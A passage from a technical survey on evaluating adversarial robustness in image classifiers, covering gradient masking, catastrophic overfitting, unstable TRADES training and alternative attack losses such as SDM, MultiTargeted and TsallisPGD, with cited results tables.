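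A long purification can also exhaust the graphics card's memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. Many evaluations have therefore used approximate gradients. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compute the full gradient with a known technique called gradient checkpointing. Their program saves only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backward, rerunning one step at a time and multiplying that step's derivative into the total. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps graphics memory use constant as the number of steps grows. In their test, ordinary backpropagation failed beyond 150 steps.

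They attacked three defences on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255. Each attack ran PGD for 100 steps and averaged 20 random purifications per gradient. The final prediction averaged 50 purifications. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | No attack | PGD with backward-pass substitution | PGD with the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous-time diffusion | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
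| discrete-time diffusion | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| energy-based, smooth activations | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

Backward-pass substitution works well against rounding, but it overstated robust accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all three. This is probably because treating purification as the identity steers the attack towards patterns that the purifier then removes. The full gradient takes that removal into account. A failed substitution attack is therefore no better evidence of robustness than a failed ordinary PGD attack, since the substitute may be a poor one.

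Other approximations varied widely in how far they reduced accuracy. Against the continuous-time diffusion defence, the method its designers used left accuracy at 91.67% on a sample of 100 images. A second method, which attacks a shortened purification process, left it at 50.59% on the full sample. This second method took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the full gradient.

The third defence needs more care. It uses an *energy-based model*, a network that assigns each image x a number U(x), which is low for realistic images. Each of its 1,500 steps moves the image slightly downhill and adds noise z:

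x ← x − (η²/2) ∇U(x) + ηz,

where η sets the step size. The step already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it requires the second derivatives of U. The original defence used an activation function made of two straight lines, which makes U piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are then zero almost everywhere. According to the chain rule, each step has the same derivative as the identity, and the exact gradient of all 1,500 steps equals the crude substitute. But ∇U still jumps from one linear piece to the next, much as a rounded pixel does.

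Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with a smooth activation, which scored 6.08%. They compare this with the 54.90% that an earlier evaluation reported for the original, which is a different network. When they attacked the original themselves, it scored about 53.5%. Its exact gradient was available but carried no information about the purification. An attacker could run the original network forwards and use the smooth activation's derivative in the backward pass. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work, so nobody knows how much of the 53.5% is real robustness. The retrained network may also be less robust than the original.

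Randomness can also make a defence look less robust than it is. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded on only one random purification of an image that the model usually classifies correctly. Under an earlier attack, the continuous-time defence had a reported accuracy of 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged 50 purifications per prediction, accuracy was 61.57%.

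### A differentiable network that hides its gradients

The defences so far all contain sudden jumps, randomness or a very long computation, which are features that someone checking for masking would look for. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found strong masking in a network with none of these. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

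Here are their results for a ResNet-18 classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy, classifier alone | Accuracy with the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 runs | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | – | 75% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 1% | 1% |
| PGD that skips the denoiser on the backward pass | – | 0% |

The denoiser barely changes the image, so an attacker can use the classifier's own gradient, and this attack succeeds on every image. The composite model is as vulnerable as the bare classifier, yet it appears almost perfectly robust when tested with PGD. Boytsov and colleagues reproduced this effect on all three datasets they tried and on several architectures, including vision transformers. They checked for numerical faults and found none, but they don't explain how so little training hides the gradient so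 well. A plausible explanation is that the training rewarded the denoiser for defeating PGD, and that making the gradients useless took a much smaller change to the weights than making the model robust.

Square Attack exposed this model's weakness because it needs only the output scores. It compares the scores before and after a random change and keeps the change if it helps the attack. Randomness in the model makes that comparison unreliable. When Boytsov and colleagues picked one of three such models at random for every query, accuracy under Square Attack was 74%, but an attack that skipped the denoisers reduced it to 3%.

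### Catastrophic overfitting

Even without any added component, a network can learn to defeat the attack it trains against. FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, so researchers have often tried to use it for adversarial training. Sometimes the training goes well at first, but then, within a few passes through the data, accuracy under FGSM rises sharply while accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*.

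Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested one such CIFAR-10 network with several budgets and compared it with a network trained on ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 70.87 | 70.50 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.14 | 63.10 |
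| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 50.86 | 45.94 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.66 | 30.32 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 31.47 | 16.96 |

The first column can't be a record of true robustness, which never rises with the budget, let alone from 38% to 91%.

FGSM training shows the network only images at a fixed distance from the originals. The network can lower its loss at those images without lowering it in between. Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, the negated margin is

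−0.1 + s(1 − s),

where s = 0 is the original image and s = 1 is the FGSM image. The network is right at both ends, where the negated margin is −0.1, and wrong halfway, where it is 0.15. FGSM jumps over the errors. PGD takes smaller steps and lands among them. Masking therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. The gradient at the original image misleads an attack that takes one full-size step, but not one that recomputes its direction on the way.

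In this example, the slope is +1 at the original image and −1 at the FGSM image. Teymourian and colleagues use such a change of direction as a warning sign. They measure it with PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after the FGSM step. If the loss is nearly linear between the two images, the gradients point in almost the same direction and PertAlign is close to 1. They show that, for small steps, the gap between PertAlign and 1 grows with the square of the step size and with how strongly the loss's curvature changes the gradient's direction. PertAlign adds almost no computation, because FGSM training already computes both gradients.

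In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at around batch 3,775, about 50 updates before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. An older alignment measure began to fall at the same time as PertAlign but needs extra passes through the network. The exact timing comes from a single run, but PertAlign also dropped when robustness collapsed on other datasets and architectures. In one run, PertAlign and the network's robustness both dropped, recovered and dropped again.

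Whether a network overfits in this way depends heavily on the setting. These are averages over repeated training runs, in per cent, with a budget of 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and PathMNIST contains microscope images of colon tissue:

| Training attack | Dataset | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 83.80 | 69.65 | 0.01 |
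| FGSM | Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 36.61 | 88.21 | 0.01 |
| FGSM | Tiny ImageNet | SENet-18 | 42.82 | 20.81 | 18.94 |
| FGSM | PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 36.54 | 80.81 | 1.94 |
| FGSM, random start | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 82.61 | 53.32 | 47.16 |
| FGSM, random start | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 84.12 | 92.10 | 0.06 |

Starting FGSM from a random point prevented the collapse on one CIFAR-10 network but not on a wider one. In several results, accuracy is higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to a region of correct labels that grows around the FGSM image while the region around the original stays small. Kurakin and others had suggested that the network may instead learn to read the label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using the true label.

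Testing with PGD reveals the failures in the table but misses others. A network trained with N-FGSM, a variant of FGSM training with stronger noise, appeared to keep 18.84% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 1.90%. With AAER, another single-step method, accuracy was 23.75% under PGD and 1.89% under AutoAttack. Both networks were trained against one-step attacks, and their gradients misled the ten-step attack as well.

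### Unstable TRADES runs

Training with many-step attacks is safer, but it can produce masking too. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, minimises

cross-entropy on the original image + β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original. The weight β sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. During training, the attack tries to make the KL term large. This resembles logit pairing, a method that researchers had abandoned because it masked gradients.

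Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that PGD gives misleading results for some TRADES training runs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. One run ended with 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a fairly ordinary gap. Another ended with 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Choosing by PGD accuracy would favor the second network, which is about half as robust. When AutoAttack's component attacks were run separately on that network, the gradient-based ones left about 19% accuracy. Square Attack, the only one that uses no gradients, left 12.15%, which by itself accounts for most of the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results.

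Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings, with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted the unstable ones:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
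| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Instability was also more common at higher learning rates. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, none of ten runs was unstable at a rate of 0.01, but all ten were at 0.05. Runs were unstable more often on datasets with more classes. With β = 1 and a batch size of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. Lowering the learning rate during training, which is common practice, didn't help at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. TRADES showed no sign of this problem with β = 6, a reasonably large batch and a check with Square Attack.

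The cause looks related to catastrophic overfitting. In some epochs of an unstable run, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on the originals, so the attack's perturbations were helping the network. In the epoch when the trouble began, the weight gradients of the KL term spiked while the cross-entropy gradients stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the network had learned to keep the two sets of probabilities close only for the images that the training attack reached. The evidence is correlational and comes from one seed.

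Some runs recovered by themselves, typically after a large update that briefly lowered ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues based a repair on this. After each epoch, their program uses the gradient at the attack's final images to estimate how much further the loss could rise. If the estimate is too high, the program adds random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the gap in normal runs, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%.

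### Can a masked model be robust?

A model can be robust even if its gradient is useless to an attack. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a gradient of zero, and no attack can change its output. Teymourian and colleagues accidentally produced such classifiers in several training runs on PathMNIST, where the network always chose the most common class. Its accuracy was 18.64% with or without an attack, which is its exact robust accuracy because its output never changes.

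In MNIST, a more useful example, most pixels of the handwritten digits are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most. A network that first compares each pixel with 0.5 therefore recovers the original value whatever the attacker does, and only the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes remain open to attack. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that their adversarially trained MNIST network had learned thresholding filters in its first layer. Thresholding makes the gradient zero for most pixels, and it also gives real protection. Rounding left the attacker's average influence unchanged in the earlier calculation because that calculation assumed evenly spread pixel values, whereas most of MNIST's are close to 0 or 1.

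The protection depends on the threat model. If the budget limits the total change instead of the change per pixel, the attacker can push a few black pixels past 0.5. The gradient for those pixels is zero because changing them has no effect until they cross the threshold, so it doesn't direct the attack toward them. Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2019 that thresholding in adversarially trained MNIST networks masks gradients from attacks with such budgets. Since the gradient can be zero whether or not the model is robust under a given budget, inspecting it can't show whether the robustness is real.

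A model can also be partly robust and heavily masked. Boytsov and colleagues put their denoiser in front of a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training, and recorded the accuracy as they added attacks:

| Budget used to train the classifier | No attack | After the gradient-based attacks | After adding Square Attack | Examples made on the bare classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
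| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |

All the attacks used ε = 8/255. The last column comes from attacking the classifier without its denoiser, then testing the full model on the resulting images. In the bottom row, gradient attacks overstate robust accuracy by at least 39 points. The remaining 43.6% is only an upper bound, but it may well be mostly real robustness. It rises steadily with the budget used in adversarial training, whereas the same denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier kept no accuracy. The first column of attack results ranks the three models in the wrong order, with the least robust first.

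An attack that doesn't rely on the masked gradient can therefore help distinguish a robust model from a merely masked one. The attacker can bypass the masking component, replace its derivative, average over its randomness or borrow examples from a similar model. These methods change the attacker's search but not the defended model's predictions, so any adversarial example they find is genuine. It also helps to compare the model with a version that lacks the suspected component. Athalye and colleagues did this with PixelDefend, a purification defence. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier, but a substitution attack reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust.

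If every such attack fails, the box may still contain errors, and only a proof can rule them out. For a black MNIST pixel behind a threshold, the proof is a line of arithmetic, since 0 + 0.3 is less than the threshold of 0.5. For a whole network, it takes a verifier such as the one by Tjeng and colleagues, which can describe thresholds with on-off variables and isn't affected by derivatives of zero.

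## When a higher loss is not a misclassification

PGD can also fail on a network whose gradients are accurate and far from saturated. It usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's probability. Whether the image is misclassified also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. A search that found the highest cross-entropy in the whole box could therefore return a correctly classified image even though the box contained an adversarial example.

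### Losses that don't settle the label

Suppose a network has K classes. If the true class has more than half of the probability, no other class can match it, so the label is right. If it has less than 1/K, the other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K and the label is wrong. Between these limits, the label may be right or wrong. In terms of cross-entropy, the limits are log 2 and log K:

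| Classes | Label always right below | Label always wrong above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 4.605 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 |

An example with a cross-entropy loss below 0.693 is always classified correctly. With ten classes, an example with a loss above 2.303 is always misclassified, and one with a loss between these limits may be classified either correctly or incorrectly. With two classes, both limits are 0.693, so the loss determines whether the example is misclassified.

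Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from a ten-class network. They compare two altered versions of the same picture, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
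| Logit of the true class | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Logit of the strongest wrong class | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |

The failed version has the higher loss. Half of its probability is spread over eight classes that are far from being the top prediction, and moving probability to those classes raises cross-entropy as much as moving it to the leading wrong class. An attack that used cross-entropy to choose between these two images would choose the failed one.

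The conflict can be much larger. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compares an output in which each of K classes has a probability close to 1/K with one in which two classes have almost half each. With ten classes, the true class might have 11% in the first output, just ahead of the others, and 49% in the second, just behind a wrong class with 51%. The first output is correct but has a loss of 2.21, compared with 0.71 for the misclassification, and the difference grows with the number of classes.

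Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits training better than attacking. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is at least 1 whenever the label is wrong, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. Training lowers this bound, which limits errors, but an attacker who raises it has no guarantee that errors will increase. They prove that maximizing the negated margin gives this guarantee, but only if the attacker finds its true maximum in the box.

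Cross-entropy can fail this way even on a linear model. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel of a cat picture by s, measured as a fraction of the budget from −1 to 1. The cat logit stays at 0, the dog logit is −0.1 − 0.2s and the frog logit is −1.6 + 1.5s.

| s | Cat | Dog | Frog | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46.5% | 51.4% | 2.1% | 0.766 | dog |
| 0 | 47.5% | 42.9% | 9.6% | 0.745 | cat |
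| 1 | 37.8% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 0.973 | cat |

At the original image, cross-entropy rises as the pixel gets brighter, mainly because the frog logit rises steeply. PGD therefore brightens the pixel until s = 1, where cross-entropy is the highest in the box but the label is still "cat". The only adversarial examples lie near the dark end of the box. An attack that maximizes the negated margin would follow the dog logit, darken the pixel and find one.

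### How often other attacks succeed where PGD fails

Liu and colleagues call an image like the failed one a "high-loss non-adversarial example". To find out how common they are, they adversarially trained six CIFAR-10 networks and looked for pictures on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. The other attacks were the Carlini–Wagner attack, FAB (the smallest-perturbation attack from AutoAttack) and Jitter, a further gradient-based attack. They give the counts for three of the networks:

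| Network | Carlini–Wagner succeeds | FAB succeeds | Jitter succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 190 | 213 | 173 |
| GoogLeNet | 192 | 212 | 180 |
| VGG-19 | 202 | 215 | 192 |

Each count is about 2% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. On average, cross-entropy was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on PGD's failed adversarial images than on the other attack's successful versions of the same pictures.

The wrong objective may not explain all of these failures. FAB's successful images lie just across the class boundary, where cross-entropy is still fairly low. Some images farther across the boundary may have a higher cross-entropy than the image PGD found. If so, PGD failed because it got stuck, and a better search with the same loss would have succeeded. The difference in loss was largest in the comparison with FAB, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

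PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack also each miss some images that the other breaks. On a ResNet-34, with 500 steps for each attack, Carlini–Wagner broke 1.57% of the test images that PGD had missed, and PGD broke 1.84% that Carlini–Wagner had missed.

### SDM: lowering one probability, then raising another

Liu and colleagues propose Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack designed to make the highest wrong-class probability exceed the true class's probability by as much as possible. They argue that a direct search for this maximum tends to get trapped, so they split the search into stages, each starting from the image the previous stage produced.

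The first stage maximises −pₜ, the negated probability of the true class. Cross-entropy rises whenever pₜ falls, so this stage is equivalent to ordinary PGD and has the same problem with saturated networks.

Each later stage has a number n, starting at 2. While the label is still right, its loss is

(p_w − pₜ) / (p_w − p₍ₙ₎ + 10⁻¹⁰),

where p_w is the highest wrong probability and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth highest probability of all the classes. In stage 2, p₍₂₎ is p_w itself, so the denominator is just the tiny constant. The sign step ignores that constant factor, and the attack simply climbs p_w − pₜ. From stage 3 onwards, the attack can also raise the loss by taking probability away from the class in nth place. In the failed example, the class in third place had 9.83%, which gives a loss of −0.96. If 0.4 percentage points moved from that class to the leading wrong class, the loss would rise to −0.86.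 The later stages therefore work against the even spread of probability that cross-entropy rewards. Once the label is wrong, the denominator changes form so that the attack keeps pushing in the same direction.

A 100-step attack consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage. The researchers chose these numbers by experiment and say that other networks or datasets may need different ones.

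SDM failed on only 16 to 20 of the roughly 200 images in each cell of the earlier table. Its advantage over PGD across the whole test set depends on how the network was trained. The following results are for two ResNet-34 networks, one with standard adversarial training and one with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. The numbers are the shares of CIFAR-10 test images that each attack left with a wrong label, so higher means stronger:

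| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% |

On the MART network, the Carlini–Wagner attack alone closed most of the gap between PGD and SDM, so the choice of objective probably matters more there than the division into stages.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, had already tried the direct search that SDM avoids. They ran PGD on p_w − pₜ and got a lower robust accuracy than with cross-entropy, DLR or the negated margin on all 29 networks they tested. The gradient of this loss is

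pₜ × (gradient of −log pₜ) + p_w × (gradient of log p_w),

so it combines ordinary cross-entropy with a push towards the leading wrong class. That second part gains weight as the wrong class catches up. A direct search is clearly workable, then, although Xie and colleagues also found that a preliminary stage on one of the two probabilities made it stronger.

### Imbalanced gradients

The negated margin is the right objective, but its gradient can mislead a local search. That gradient is ∇z_w − ∇zₜ, where z_w is the highest wrong logit. If one term is much larger than the other, it alone determines the direction of the step. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) identify this imbalance as a cause of overestimated robustness.

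Suppose that raising a certain pixel by one unit lowers the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The negated margin rises by 2, so PGD raises the pixel. If the true logit soon levels off, the attack stops making progress before the label changes. Lowering the pixel would have reduced the negated margin at first, because the true logit would have risen faster than the wrong one. But if the wrong logit had kept rising, it could have overtaken the true one.

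Ma and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained by adversarial interpolation. The negated margin was flat in the direction that lowered the true logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by raising the true logit. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true logit is 2.864 in the successful image and 1.438 in the failed one.

To measure the imbalance, they take the coordinates on which the two terms disagree and group them by which term is larger. They add up the gradient magnitudes in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means the terms are balanced. A high ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably indicate the size of the error. The ratio was higher for MART than for a defence called sensible adversarial training, yet MART's robust accuracy under PGD was only about 4 percentage points higher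 than under their own attack, compared with 21 points for the other defence.

That attack is called *margin decomposition*. In a 100-step run, the first 20 steps maximize only one term, either z_w or −zₜ, and the remaining 80 maximize the full negated margin. Restarts alternate between the two terms. On the adversarial-interpolation network, robust accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under margin decomposition. Some of this difference may come from step size, because PGD took small fixed steps while margin decomposition started with steps of 2ε and gradually shortened them.

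One likely cause of the imbalance is *label smoothing*, a training technique that asks the network to give some probability to every wrong class instead of putting it all on the right one. This encourages equal logits for the wrong classes and makes their input gradients small. To test the explanation, Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network with and without smoothing:

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, margin decomposition |
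|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing did not make the adversarially trained networks more robust to the stronger attack, although an evaluation with PGD alone would have suggested a gain of almost six points. Smoothing may also make cross-entropy a worse objective for the attack, because an output that divides probability evenly among the wrong classes can have a high loss while the correct class still ranks first.

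### Trying each wrong class

An untargeted attack on the negated margin follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. In the cat example, the frog logit rises above the dog logit at about s = 0.88, so an attack that starts randomly beyond that point moves up to s = 1 and fails. A targeted attack that maximised the dog logit minus the cat logit would reach the adversarial example at s = −1 from every start.

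Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their MultiTargeted attack chooses a different wrong class i for each run and maximises zᵢ − zₜ. In their one-dimensional example, half of the starting points lead the untargeted attack to the wrong end of the range, so two untargeted runs succeed 75% of the time, while two targeted runs always succeed.

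They prove that this works for any classifier whose logits are linear within the box. Each difference zᵢ − zₜ is then linear too, so climbing it reaches its maximum from any starting point. The largest of several linear functions can have separate peaks, so the untargeted attack may stop at one that isn't the highest. With K classes, K − 1 targeted runs are enough to find the best point.

In a million trials with random three-class linear models, two untargeted runs found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable. This is a problem for evaluations of robust networks, since a good classifier usually leaves few wrong classes within reach.

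Real networks aren't linear, but adversarial training tends to make them closer to linear within the box. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with a carefully tuned untargeted attack, giving both the same number of gradient computations. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.51% under the untargeted attack and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. On a TRADES network, it was 53.70% and 53.07%. On an MNIST network, the untargeted attack was slightly stronger, with robust accuracy at 88.21% against 88.43% under MultiTargeted. That network was far from linear around its test images, and the untargeted attack could use all 1,800 of its runs on one loss, while MultiTargeted had 200 for each class.

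Robey and colleagues also attack every wrong class, using the standard optimiser RMSprop. With only 30 steps per class, their attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine CIFAR-10 networks. Targeted APGD with 30 steps matched or slightly beat it on all nine, so the attack's strength seems to come from the targets rather than the optimiser.

### Changing the loss and nothing else

Many of these comparisons change the step rule along with the loss. In their main experiments, Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran APGD for 100 steps with a single restart and changed only the loss, or the losses used in different phases. One of their networks, a large convolutional network called WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-100, classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 48.12% with cross-entropy, 43.92% with DLR and 42.70% with the targeted version of DLR.

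Doldo and colleagues tested the same network. Both papers give the same dataset, architecture and ordinary accuracy, and both cite the same 2023 paper by Wang and others as its source. Xie and colleagues appear to have used it too, since their figure for ordinary accuracy differs by only one image in 10,000. All the results below are for ε = 8/255:

| Source | Attack | Loss | Steps | Robust accuracy |
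|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doldo and colleagues | PGD | cross-entropy | up to 1,000 | 48.19% |
| Xie and colleagues | PGD | cross-entropy | 100 | 48.19% |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity | APGD | cross-entropy | 100 | 48.12% |
| Doldo and colleagues | PGD with random jumps | cross-entropy | up to 500 | 47.85% |
| Xie and colleagues | PGD | DLR | 100 | 43.93% |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity | APGD | DLR | 100 | 43.92% |
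| Xie and colleagues | PGD | negated margin | 100 | 43.90% |
| Xie and colleagues | PGD | p_w − pₜ | 100 | 43.66% |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity | APGD | targeted DLR | 100 per class | 42.70% |
| Xie and colleagues | AutoAttack | several | several attacks | 42.68% |

With cross-entropy, running ten times as many steps made no difference. The median failed search on this network had started to repeat itself after 34 steps, so a longer run had little chance of helping. Random jumps after each cycle gained a third of a point. Changing the loss gained more than four points with either step rule, so cross-entropy was a poor objective for this network. Saturation is an unlikely explanation, because DLR and the negated margin gave almost identical results and the margin doesn't correct for the scale of the logits.

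Doldo and colleagues reported only cross-entropy results for APGD because they had seen "only marginal differences" with DLR. They gave no DLR figures, and the differences can't be marginal for this network if the other two teams' results are correct.

The targeted attack took 5.7 times as long as the untargeted one. Al-Najjar and Jelasity came close to the targeted attack's result without the extra time. Their best untargeted version reached 42.88%. It combines the mixture of cross-entropy and DLR with a few early steps away from the class ranked tenth.

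On eight of the 11 ImageNet networks that Xie and colleagues tested, PGD was slightly stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the range of loss values at which an input may or may not be misclassified is wider than on CIFAR-100. The width of that range therefore doesn't predict how much cross-entropy weakens the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the negated margin is the most reliable single loss on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Alternating cross-entropy with the negated margin within one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and alternating cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

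### Segmentation: one attack, thousands of labels

A *semantic segmentation* network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel of a picture. The attacker wants one small change to the picture that makes as many of these labels wrong as possible. The simplest surrogate loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels, which creates a conflict between pixels.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 1% at one pixel and 90% at another. The network already misclassifies the first pixel and classifies the second correctly. Lowering the first probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.30 to the total loss but no new error. Lowering the second from 90% to 45% adds only 0.69, although it may change the label. The gradient also favors the first pixel, because the true class's logit has a weight of 0.99 there and 0.10 at the second. PGD therefore keeps raising the loss at pixels that are already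 misclassified.

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace each pixel's cross-entropy with

(1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

where p is the true class's probability and q is a number that the attacker chooses. As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, it multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). With q = −2, the factor is p³, which is about 0.73 for the pixel at 90% and one millionth for the pixel at 1%. The attack then works almost entirely on the pixel that is still right.

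In segmentation, this factor differs from pixel to pixel, so it changes the direction of the combined gradient. If the attack had only one label to change, the sign function would remove the factor.

No single value of q worked best everywhere, so TsallisPGD starts at q = −2, which favours confidently correct pixels, and raises q steadily to 1 over 300 steps. Matyasko and colleagues compared it with five other losses, using APGD's step rule for all. One of these, masked cross-entropy, limits the influence of pixels that are already misclassified. The table shows the percentage of pixels that an adversarially trained network still labelled correctly on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes. Without an attack, the figure was 92.7%.

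| Budget | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| 8/255 | 77.2% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| 12/255 | 53.1% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

The choice of loss hardly matters at the smallest budget, but at the largest, cross-entropy overstates the network's accuracy by at least 22 points. A plausible reason is that a larger budget produces more misclassified pixels, so more of the attack goes toward raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy removes nearly all of the excess, so most of the improvement there comes from reducing the weight on misclassified pixels.

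Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six attacks by pixel accuracy, at 1.38. Masked cross-entropy came second at 2.43, and plain cross-entropy came last at 5.95. But on one adversarially trained network for street scenes, with a budget of 1/255, masked cross-entropy was stronger, leaving 2.7% of pixels correct, compared with 4.1% for TsallisPGD and 16.2% for plain cross-entropy. TsallisPGD's results are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy. In a separate comparison on the Pascal VOC network at 12/255, combining attacks with several fixed values of q reduced accuracy to 27.2%.

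## Local maxima and the claim that PGD represents all first-order attacks

Even with accurate gradients and the right loss, an attack can stop at a peak where the network still classifies the input correctly, while an adversarial example lies on another peak in the box. Mądry and colleagues argued that this seldom matters in practice, because the peaks that PGD reaches all have similar losses. They also conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients.

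### Peaks, edges and plateaus

A local maximum is a point in the box whose loss no small allowed move can raise. For a smooth loss, every coordinate at such a point meets one of these conditions:

- It lies strictly between its limits, and its gradient entry is zero.
- It is at its upper limit, and its gradient entry is positive or zero.
- It is at its lower limit, and its gradient entry is negative or zero.

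A local maximum on the surface of the box can therefore have a large gradient. The earlier two-pixel search ended at such a maximum, the corner (0.60, 0.60), where the gradient was (3, 0.5) but neither pixel could go any higher. The conditions don't guarantee a maximum, since the gradient is also zero at a local minimum inside the box.

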